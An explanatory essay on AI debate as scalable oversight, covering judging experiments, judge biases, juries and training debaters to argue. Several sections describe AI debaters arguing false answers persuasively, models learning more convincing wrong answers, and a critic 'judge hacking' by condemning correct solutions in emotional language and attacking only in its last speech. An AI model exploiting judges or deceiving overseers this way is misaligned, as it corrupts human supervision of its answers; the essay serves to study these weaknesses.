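Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which predict how often one player will beat another. If two players have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first player's chance of winning is

*p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))*

The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings. A player who leads by 100 points should win 64% of the time, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. In the lawsuit formula with *a* equal to 1, outspending an opponent ten to one also multiplies the odds by ten.

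Khan and colleagues rated 20 AI debaters, built from four language models with varying amounts of help in choosing or revising their arguments. Each debater played four others of roughly similar rank on 291 questions about hidden stories. Opponents swapped sides so that each argued for both answers. The researchers calculated the ratings that best predicted the match results. Calculating ratings this way doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could also measure debating skill on questions nobody can yet settle.

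A rating describes how well a debater does before a particular judge. In one matchup, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo won 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 25% when Claude 2.1 judged the same debates, and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The weaker judges were less able to tell a good debater from a poor one.

Favouritism could also affect the ratings. Khan's team saw no clear sign that judges preferred debaters built on their own model. But in a smaller tournament, Kenton and colleagues noticed that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that models prefer arguments from their own family.

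### Is the truth easier to defend?

Both teams also gave each debater two ratings, one for arguing the true side and one for arguing the false side. The difference between the ratings measures the *truth advantage*, which is how much more likely a debater of a given skill is to win when assigned the true side.

In Khan's tournament, debaters were more persuasive on the true side, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters. When copies of the same debater then argued over 400 new questions, judges were more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. This was encouraging in 2024 because it suggested that developers could get more accurate verdicts simply by training models to win debates.

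Kenton's team found a weaker pattern. All five of their debaters did better when arguing for the truth, but this advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill only on questions about a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, the advantage showed no clear trend with skill, and better debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy. The results suggest that a case for the truth tends to be more convincing than a case for a falsehood. They don't show whether a lie is easy to refute, because the debates consisted only of opening arguments and neither side could reply to the other.

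The models' training may also have inflated the advantage of arguing for the truth. Developers train chatbots to be honest, and Khan's team found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. When the researchers gave the dishonest debater tips on deception, the judge became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make concessions rarer and chose questions with a plausible wrong answer, but a model not trained to be honest might still lie more effectively than these did.

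### How much skill cancels the truth?

Neither team worked out how large a skill gap would outweigh the truth, but some arithmetic on Khan's figures gives a rough answer. When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated and the same model judged without the story, the judge was right 75.6% of the time. The debaters were equally skilled, so the honest one's only advantage was the truth. According to the Elo formula, a player who wins 75.6% of the time has a lead of about 196 points. Having the truth is therefore like starting with a 196-point handicap in one's favour, and a more skilled liar has to overcome it:

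| Liar's lead in skill (Elo points) | Honest debater's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 150 | 57% |
| 196 | 50% |
| 250 | 42% |
| 400 | 24% |

Once the liar is more than 196 points better, the honest debater is more likely to lose than to win.

Some models in the tournament were further apart than this. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo, averaged over debates in which it argued for the truth and debates in which it didn't. If arguing for the truth gives a 196-point advantage, a skill gap of about 330 points would produce that average. GPT-3.5-Turbo would then win about 32% of debates when it was honest and GPT-4-Turbo was lying, and 5% when the roles were reversed. The 32% is probably too high, because the truth helped weaker debaters less.

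These figures come from old models and more than one set of questions, so the 196-point threshold won't apply elsewhere. But the calculation shows why the 2018 proposal matches equal copies of a model against each other. With no skill gap, even a modest advantage from arguing for the truth makes the honest debater the likely winner. If developers instead had an older, trusted model argue against a new one, the new model might win with false answers because it argued better.

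### A stronger pair of debaters, or a stronger judge

Two equal debaters can still both be much more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* studies this by treating debate as a game between the debaters and the judge, which the judge wins by reaching the right verdict. The paper rates each model separately as a debater and as a judge, and compares these ratings with the model's general ability. The measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

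On questions about common misconceptions, models with greater general ability were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at leading judges to wrong verdicts. Results were similar on hidden stories and logic puzzles. On a fourth set, made up of reading questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

Accuracy in this game depended mainly on the judge. The flat debater ratings are partly reassuring, since more capable debaters did not mislead judges more often, probably because a better model argues better for both answers and the gains cancel out. But if debaters' skill doesn't affect the verdict, it doesn't help the judge either, which is less hopeful than Khan's finding that better debaters made judges more accurate.

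The researchers also considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. They estimate that a chain of debates would succeed 51.7% of the time when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first in general ability, and less often when the gap is larger.

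A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates between two answers, so nobody should rely on such a chain. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from lines fitted to the ratings, and votes on a chatbot website partly measure which answers people like.

### Speaking second

Two copies of the same debater may still have unequal chances if one speaks last. The last speaker can attack everything its opponent has said, and the opponent cannot reply. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debater that moved second did better.

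In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models take turns arguing about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, with a less capable model as the judge. Each pair of models held 290 debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if the order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was the most uneven pairing, OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, perhaps because o3 was so much better that the order rarely decided the result.

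A large order effect is compatible with Kenton's finding that judges were about equally accurate whether debaters took turns or spoke at the same time, because the effect can mostly cancel out in the average. Suppose the truth is worth 196 points and speaking second is worth 80. The honest debater then wins 83% of the time when it speaks second and 66% when it speaks first. The average is 75%, only one point lower than with no order effect. A researcher looking at average accuracy would probably miss the effect, even though it makes an honest debater who speaks first much less likely to win.

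The simplest remedy is for both debaters to write each speech at the same time, so that neither gets an extra reply. The judge still has to read one speech before the other, and AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second. Khan and colleagues therefore had the judge decide each debate twice, with the printed order swapped the second time. Swapping the order doesn't work when debaters take turns, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers, so they have to repeat the whole debate with the other debater opening.

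### Arguing against one's own stated belief

Copies of one model also tend to give the same answer to a question, so in a debate one of them has to defend an answer that the model would normally reject.

To find out whether this is a disadvantage, Carro and colleagues first asked each of their four models 300 questions several times and in different words. They counted a consistent answer as the model's belief, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. They acknowledge that this is a rather weak test of belief, but it identifies the side a model takes when nobody has assigned it one.

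All four models won more often when they argued for the side they believed. But another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, and it tended to prefer arguments that went against the debater's belief. It rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people.

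A simpler explanation is the judge's own opinions. Most chatbots would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether to look up answers during an online exam. If the judge agreed with the debaters' beliefs, a debater arguing for its own belief would also be arguing for the judge's. In both debate formats, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time on average, whoever defended it, so a debater could write the better arguments and still lose.

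Debaters who choose their own sides may still argue against what they believe. When the researchers described a judge whose character suggested an opinion opposite to the models' own, the models often chose to defend the judge's presumed view. Without such a description, they rarely argued against their own view.

Carro's questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show how belief affects accuracy. But it suggests that some of the truth advantage in other experiments might be an advantage for the side the model believes. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of Khan's questions correctly when it could read the story, so the true side was nearly always the side it believed. When a model is wrong, its belief would instead help the debater arguing for the wrong answer, and those are the questions on which a supervisor most needs the debate to work.

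### People against AI

A person debating an AI system would not share its beliefs, but might be a much weaker debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI systems persuade. Earlier research had suggested that AI systems could match or surpass ordinary people recruited online, so this study also included experts with large cash incentives.

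Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with one human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Points of agreement gained | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
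| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what it would have said at any point in their conversations. They gained 9.7 points after this coaching, but the improvement over their earlier results was not statistically significant, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

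The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The limits changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

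Persuasiveness and accuracy were only loosely connected here. The policy proposals had no correct answer, and a persuader succeeded by moving people towards whichever position it had to defend. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of checkable claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information, since whether they thought it had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how often its claims were inaccurate.

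Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, with no opponent to point out false claims, so their experiment resembles a consultancy more than a debate. A human opponent could expose some of the AI's errors, but would struggle to answer 37 claims in the time it takes to write a few short messages. Strict word limits for both sides would remove much of this disadvantage, but might not be enough on a technical subject, where the AI could also know more or reason better.

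## Does debate correct a judge's biases or exploit them?

Two equally good debaters may have unequal chances if the judge leans towards one side before they start. Suppose the householder with the cracked wall believes that all builders skimp on concrete. If the footing is sound, the builder has to change her mind, while his rival only has to agree with her. Hearing the builder's side might correct her prejudice, but the debate also gives his rival a chance to exploit it.

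### Judges who already hold a view

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied this problem with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm opinions. Judges with mainstream or sceptical views assessed the claims with help from either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI consultant. According to Carro and colleagues, who later ran a similar experiment on less familiar subjects, debate in Rahman's study improved people's accuracy and did better than consultancy.

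Carro's team recruited 507 people as judges and chose ten scientific and technological developments as topics, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Nobody judged more than one debate, so an earlier debate couldn't influence a later verdict.

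This group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a lone consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group's gain is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards, which is not clearly better than the average of 46 expected from tossing a coin. The debate group also started unusually low, since the other four groups started between 50% and 52%. If some of its members had guessed badly the first time, they would tend to do better on a second attempt even if they learned nothing.

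Two other groups also read a debate, before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither increase was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but it is somewhat reassuring that both groups improved. Across all three groups the gain was about ten percentage points, which is probably a better estimate than sixteen.

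The researchers also tested whether people who changed their minds would answer related questions better. One group read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, and then answered a question about a crash in 2000. After the debates, 58.4% of this group chose correctly (plausible range 49% to 67%), which was not significantly better than guessing. This group finished with almost the same accuracy as the main debate group, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the true difference between the groups could be more than 13 points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit transfers.

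Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who had read a debate on their question were right in 61% of all verdicts and in 74% of the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence.

### Model judges with an assigned belief

AI judges gave mixed results. When assigned no belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be due to chance. Google's small Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, a change that is almost certainly not due to chance.

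Carro and colleagues then instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 was right before and after each procedure.

| Belief assigned to the judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved both the judges who started out right and those who started out wrong slightly further towards their initial belief. Consultancy moved both groups away from it, which helped the judges who started out wrong and harmed the others. One possible reason is that a judge in a debate always hears somebody defend her view, whereas a consultant contradicts her half of the time.

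Other models responded differently. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These differences may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they revise their beliefs. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and they accept that a model might interpret these instructions as contradictory.

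The results suggest that debate helps most when it supplies a fact the judge lacks, and less when she has to give up something she believes. The AI judges had probably seen most of the relevant facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. This would also explain why AI judges gained so much in the hidden-story experiments, where debate supplied facts they lacked.

### The same case, presented differently

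A debater can also exploit weaknesses in judgment that have nothing to do with the topic. Gefei Liu and colleagues tested four of these in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Judges may give too much weight to whatever they hear first (*anchoring*), overlook faulty logic, trust technical language, or prefer longer arguments.

The debates concerned four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the facts but not invent any. The researchers then rewrote the speeches of either the true or the false side to appeal to one of the four weaknesses. Each of 369 people read one debate, altered or unaltered, and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

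The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, because only a fraction of the participants saw each one. The largest estimate was for longer arguments, but these also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate persuasion.

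Liu and colleagues tested the altered debates on six AI judges in advance. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away from it, and they rewrote those that failed. The 8.6 points therefore come from speeches that had already worked on a model, and a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. The selection isn't wholly artificial, though, since a debater in training would also try many speeches and keep the ones that won.

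A more serious weakness of the design, as a test of debate, is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent therefore never had a chance to point out the faulty logic or translate the jargon, which is what an opponent is supposed to do. The experiment shows that presentation can affect a judge who hears two sides, but not how much of that effect would remain after a direct reply.

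A reply might help, because people who noticed the bias resisted it more. Only 88 participants (30%) correctly identified the altered side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But they may have been more careful readers. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate.

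Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of the rhetorical changes, and earlier experiments with AI judges found the opposite, an advantage for the second speaker. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where it spoke first were easier to solve, that alone could produce the gap.

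If both debaters can use a device equally well, its effects may largely cancel out. The danger is greater when the device suits false claims better than true ones, or when only the dishonest debater is willing to use it. Liu's team told the debaters how to argue, so the experiment can't show which devices models would discover for themselves.

### Trusting the system that is being checked

People who supervise an AI system often know its answer and believe the system is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could check such answers without an opponent to help them.

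In the study, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own estimate, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

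The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference chance could easily explain. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would have done at least as well. On average, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less in those cases.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. That is good evidence only if their search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and a search finds 80% of its mistakes. A person who finds nothing should then be about 94% confident in the answer. If the search finds only 20% of mistakes, she should be about 79% confident, barely above the initial 75%. The participants' searches were probably closer to the 20% case. For the problems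 GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An opponent might have found the contradicting evidence that these people missed, but Recchia's main study didn't include one. In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering, and half of them also read one argument for each answer. People who didn't read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's 75% on its own. Those who did were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Reading both arguments may therefore have prevented some of the loss in accuracy, but people still did no better than if they had just accepted the model's answer.

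Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On general-knowledge questions, people did best when they hadn't consulted the model, and longer conversations were associated with more mistakes. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy raises the combined score without anyone having to catch an error, so it offers no protection once the model knows more than the person about everything.

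### Why some errors average out

Training a model uses many verdicts, so one bad verdict does little harm. The effect of repeated errors depends on whether they are random or systematic.

Suppose a true answer deserves 7 out of 10 and a false one deserves 5, but the judge is tired and her ratings are typically 3 points too high or too low. If her errors are independent, the average of 900 ratings will typically be off by only a tenth of a point, and training will favour the true answer. But if she also adds 3 points to anything in technical language, a false answer full of jargon will average 8, and collecting more ratings won't correct that error.

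Training then makes the problem worse. Even if only one false answer in a hundred uses jargon at first, those answers earn higher rewards than the rest, so the model learns to produce more of them. A judging error that rarely mattered at the start can end up deciding most verdicts. A debater who wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors is said to be *judge hacking*. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges are vulnerable to similar exploitation when a single model trains on their scores.

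AI judges tend to err by accepting wrong solutions more often than by rejecting right ones. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and procedures that Elasky and colleagues examined, accepted wrong solutions made up at least 70% of the errors, even though most of the solutions were right.

People's errors are harder to measure, but UK AISI lists many possible sources, including personal assumptions, limited attention and moral blind spots. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. They say researchers have barely studied these judgments, although developers rely on them at every stage of training.

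An opponent can make a judge's errors harder to exploit without correcting them. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a follow-up to the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed parts of an image. The judge did not learn during the test. As the agents became better at choosing what to show, accuracy fell with a lone consultant but held steady with two debaters. But debate was barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on many random selections from the image, so the opponent seemed mainly to stop the other agent from exploiting the judge's errors. When the judges could also learn, debate was only about as good as consultancy.

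### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to protect a debate from the judge's mistakes even when nobody knows which answers are wrong. He assumed that the judge answers at most a small fraction *ε* (epsilon) of questions wrongly.

Before the debate, the critic chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction *ε* of the questions the judge might face. If a marked question comes up, the critic can replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes. The proposer wins only if its argument survives.

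Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is one in a thousand, so the critic may mark ten. If the proposer's argument is a chain of five steps, the critic marks one of them, reverses the judge's answer, and wins. If the proposer has 31 separate pieces of evidence and any 16 would be enough, the critic can overturn ten and still lose, because 21 remain.

A false claim can't win under this rule if both debaters play perfectly, because it could succeed only through the judge's real mistakes, and the critic may mark those questions and correct the answers. But some true claims lose too. Irving shows that, with debaters of unlimited ability, the proposer can win if and only if there is an argument that would survive any errors on a fraction *ε* of the questions. He doesn't know how far this holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

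The rule might be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests questioning a saved copy of the critic, as in the cross-examination of AI debaters. For each question that reaches the judge, the organisers ask the copy whether it would have marked that question, then reset the copy. They also test it on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. This requires the copy to have worked out its objections in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

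The protocol also depends heavily on what "a small fraction of questions" means. A judge might be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions people normally ask her, but debaters could steer the whole debate into strange cases where she is nearly always wrong. The organisers can instead count errors among the questions that trained debaters actually ask, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that she is rarely wrong about those.

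In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry, that if the critic chooses its rule after seeing the topic, everything relevant to the dispute may fit within its allowance. Questions about one garden wall are a tiny fraction of all the questions a judge might face, so the critic could mark every one of them and defeat any argument about the wall.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure *ε* without known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could recheck some of the judge's answers. Failing that, developers could raise *ε* until debates stopped being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. He acknowledged that this second method would set *ε* based on usefulness rather than safety.

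### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Several judges may also help if they have different weaknesses. Suppose three judges each make mistakes on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of questions. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong on 10%, and adding more judges of the same kind won't lower that rate.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking, as Carro and colleagues report. Voudouris and colleagues also stressed that a jury must withstand the worst claims a debater could find, which good average performance doesn't guarantee. A debater can fool even the three independent judges on 2.8% of questions, and one who could always steer the debate to one of those questions would always win.

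*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much voting helps when judges share mistakes. If *K* judges are each wrong with probability *ε*, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the jury's average error is

*ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K*

(Here *ε* is each judge's error rate, and *ρ* is unrelated to the *ρ* in prover-estimator debate.) The table shows this variance as a share of a single judge's variance.

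| Correlation between judges' errors | 3 judges | 7 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The best AI judges in that study made mostly the same mistakes. The best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and cost three times as much to run.

A single faulty judge can also distort a panel's average score. If two judges score an answer 6 and 7 and a faulty third gives it 1,000, the average is about 338, but the median is still 7. *RoPoLL* offers a more general method of this kind for combining AI judges' scores, which can tolerate faults in up to half the judges.

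Carro and colleagues formed juries by grouping people's individual answers after the fact. Under a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. The juries consist of the same people whose individual results appear above, so this isn't separate evidence that debate works. Voting itself added little, since about 61% of individual verdicts were already right after a debate. The gain looks large partly because the juries started so low. When judges are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is usually less accurate than its members.

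Discussing the debate in groups of two to four did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When people discussed the debate with two AI systems instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Discussion among AI judges sometimes made them less accurate. In one experiment, each jury had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned a true belief and the others a false one, so that one side had a majority of one. In the three-judge juries, 25% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% in the majority. When the jury had to agree, 54% of the minority gave in, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

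Judges also gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In the three-judge juries, minority judges who had been assigned the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those assigned the false belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In juries of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in these discussions, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judges with a false belief may just have followed their instructions more rigidly.

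The pattern reversed when the judges were different models with different assigned personalities. In diverse juries of seven, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of assigning different personalities. The reversal was not statistically reliable in juries of three.

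*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that discussion can make AI judges worse. Debate between the judges amplified all four biases measured, including favouring longer answers and following the majority, after the first round. It therefore seems safer to collect each judge's verdict before the judges hear from one another. Carro's team did not test voting in diverse juries, so nobody yet knows whether independent votes from different models would do better than discussion between them.

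## Does training models to debate make their answers more accurate?

The debaters in a judging experiment don't learn from the verdicts, so such experiments can't show whether training models to debate makes their answers more accurate. Suppose the two contractors had argued before the householder ten thousand times, and each had kept using whatever worked. She would end up hearing different arguments, some of them suited to the mistakes she tends to make. Training changes a model in the same way, by reinforcing whatever wins.

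Theorems about perfect play don't settle the question either, because they describe which answers a judge could confirm, not what models learn in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Guan and Hou's prover and estimator, for example, had the right incentives but learned very little.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that testing a judge before training can give a misleading picture of how well it will work afterward. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, and the same model judged the answers, with no opposing debater. About 21% of the answers were right. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were of some use. After training on those verdicts, the model still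 got only about 20% right, but the judge accepted 91% of its wrong answers. A frozen copy of the original judge showed nearly the same change, so the model had learned to give more convincing wrong answers, rather than the judge becoming more lenient.

### One training step

Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing such mistakes. In the experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, one model played both proposer and critic, and a training step worked roughly like this:

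1. The training program gives the model a mathematics problem and picks one of the two roles to train.
2. To train the proposer, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each. To train the critic, it writes one solution and several critiques of it.
3. A *frozen* judge, a weaker model that never changes during training, reads each exchange and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
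4. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.
5. The program adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

Suppose the model writes four critiques of one solution. The judge votes eight times after reading each critique, and the solution gets 6, 6, 5 and 1 votes. The critiques receive rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.875. Training will make the model write more critiques like the last one, whether that critique found a real mistake or invented one, because no part of this step uses the correct answer.

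Kenton and colleagues care mainly about whether the proposer's answers become more accurate, since only its opening answer is useful after training. They therefore mostly don't mind if the critic lies, and compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts.

Training models to debate can make their answers more accurate even if the judge is usually wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct only 42% of the time, but a right answer still receives three times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training favours right answers.

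### Training debaters to defend assigned answers

Early attempts used the hidden-story questions from the judging experiments. Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes training Claude 2 to write one argument for each of two answers. The argument the judge preferred received a positive reward, and the other received a negative reward of the same size. Both rewards were larger when the judge's preference was stronger. Meanwhile, the researchers trained the judge on the correct answers to the training questions.

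Training raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate when it heard better debaters, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge. That training requires questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan suggested training a judge on such questions and then freezing it for use on new tasks, but left this for future work.

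Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training debaters made the judge more accurate. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo already trained on human verdicts from earlier debates, and they didn't train it further. The debater was a much smaller Llama model. It wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training taught it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side's answer.

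The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with this debater than with the starting version. Consultants also learned to persuade the judge, but this did not make the judge more accurate.

What the models learned may explain the difference. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while consultants mostly repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the arguments. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

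Refutation doesn't seem to have mattered much. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time when it read side by side the cases of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side worked as well as debates with two.

Both studies measured whether the judge picked the right answer. Since the models had to defend false answers half the time, neither study could show whether a model's own answers would improve.

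### Better answers and worse verdicts

In 2026, several teams let the proposer write its own answer. In a research update, Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a smaller Llama model as the judge. They compared debate with training a proposer alone on the same judge's verdicts, and with training one on the correct answers.

Answers improved under all these methods. As the researchers had hoped, debate did better than the lone proposer but worse than training on correct answers. When they replaced the judge with a model as capable as the debaters, the methods gave similar results, because that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

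Meanwhile, the critic learned to hack the judge by condemning correct solutions as incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language, and the weak judge often agreed. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, it learned to approve of the solution at first and then attack it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions, but the proposer's answers kept improving.

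The results shown came from a single random seed, so another run might have gone differently. The team also put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the lone proposer. They regarded the results as encouraging but preliminary. They blamed the judge hacking on the rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, whatever its merits, and let the critic speak last. They suggested penalising the critic for objections the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

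### Selecting arguments instead of training

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould et al., 2026), the first study from the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, used *best-of-N selection* in place of training, which takes more compute. In this method, a model writes *N* responses and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest. A larger *N* selects more strongly for whatever the judge scores highly.

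Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and weaker models judged them. Each question took about 52,500 responses and $500, so the main experiments covered only 28 questions, on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

On the programming questions, the solutions the judge rated highest were less accurate than solutions picked at random. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the puzzles but worsened results on the proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer a larger thinking budget matched to the debate's length.

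The researchers also applied selection to the critic, to imitate self-play in which both sides improve. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to the accuracy of the answers. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than finding the most damaging one.

One of their examples, a question about random walks, shows how a harsh critique can win. In a simple case, a counter starts on the middle one of three squares in a row and moves to a random neighbouring square until it has visited both ends. The proposer's formula gave an average of 6 moves. A strong critique put the correct average at 4, and the judge then gave the solution no chance of being right.

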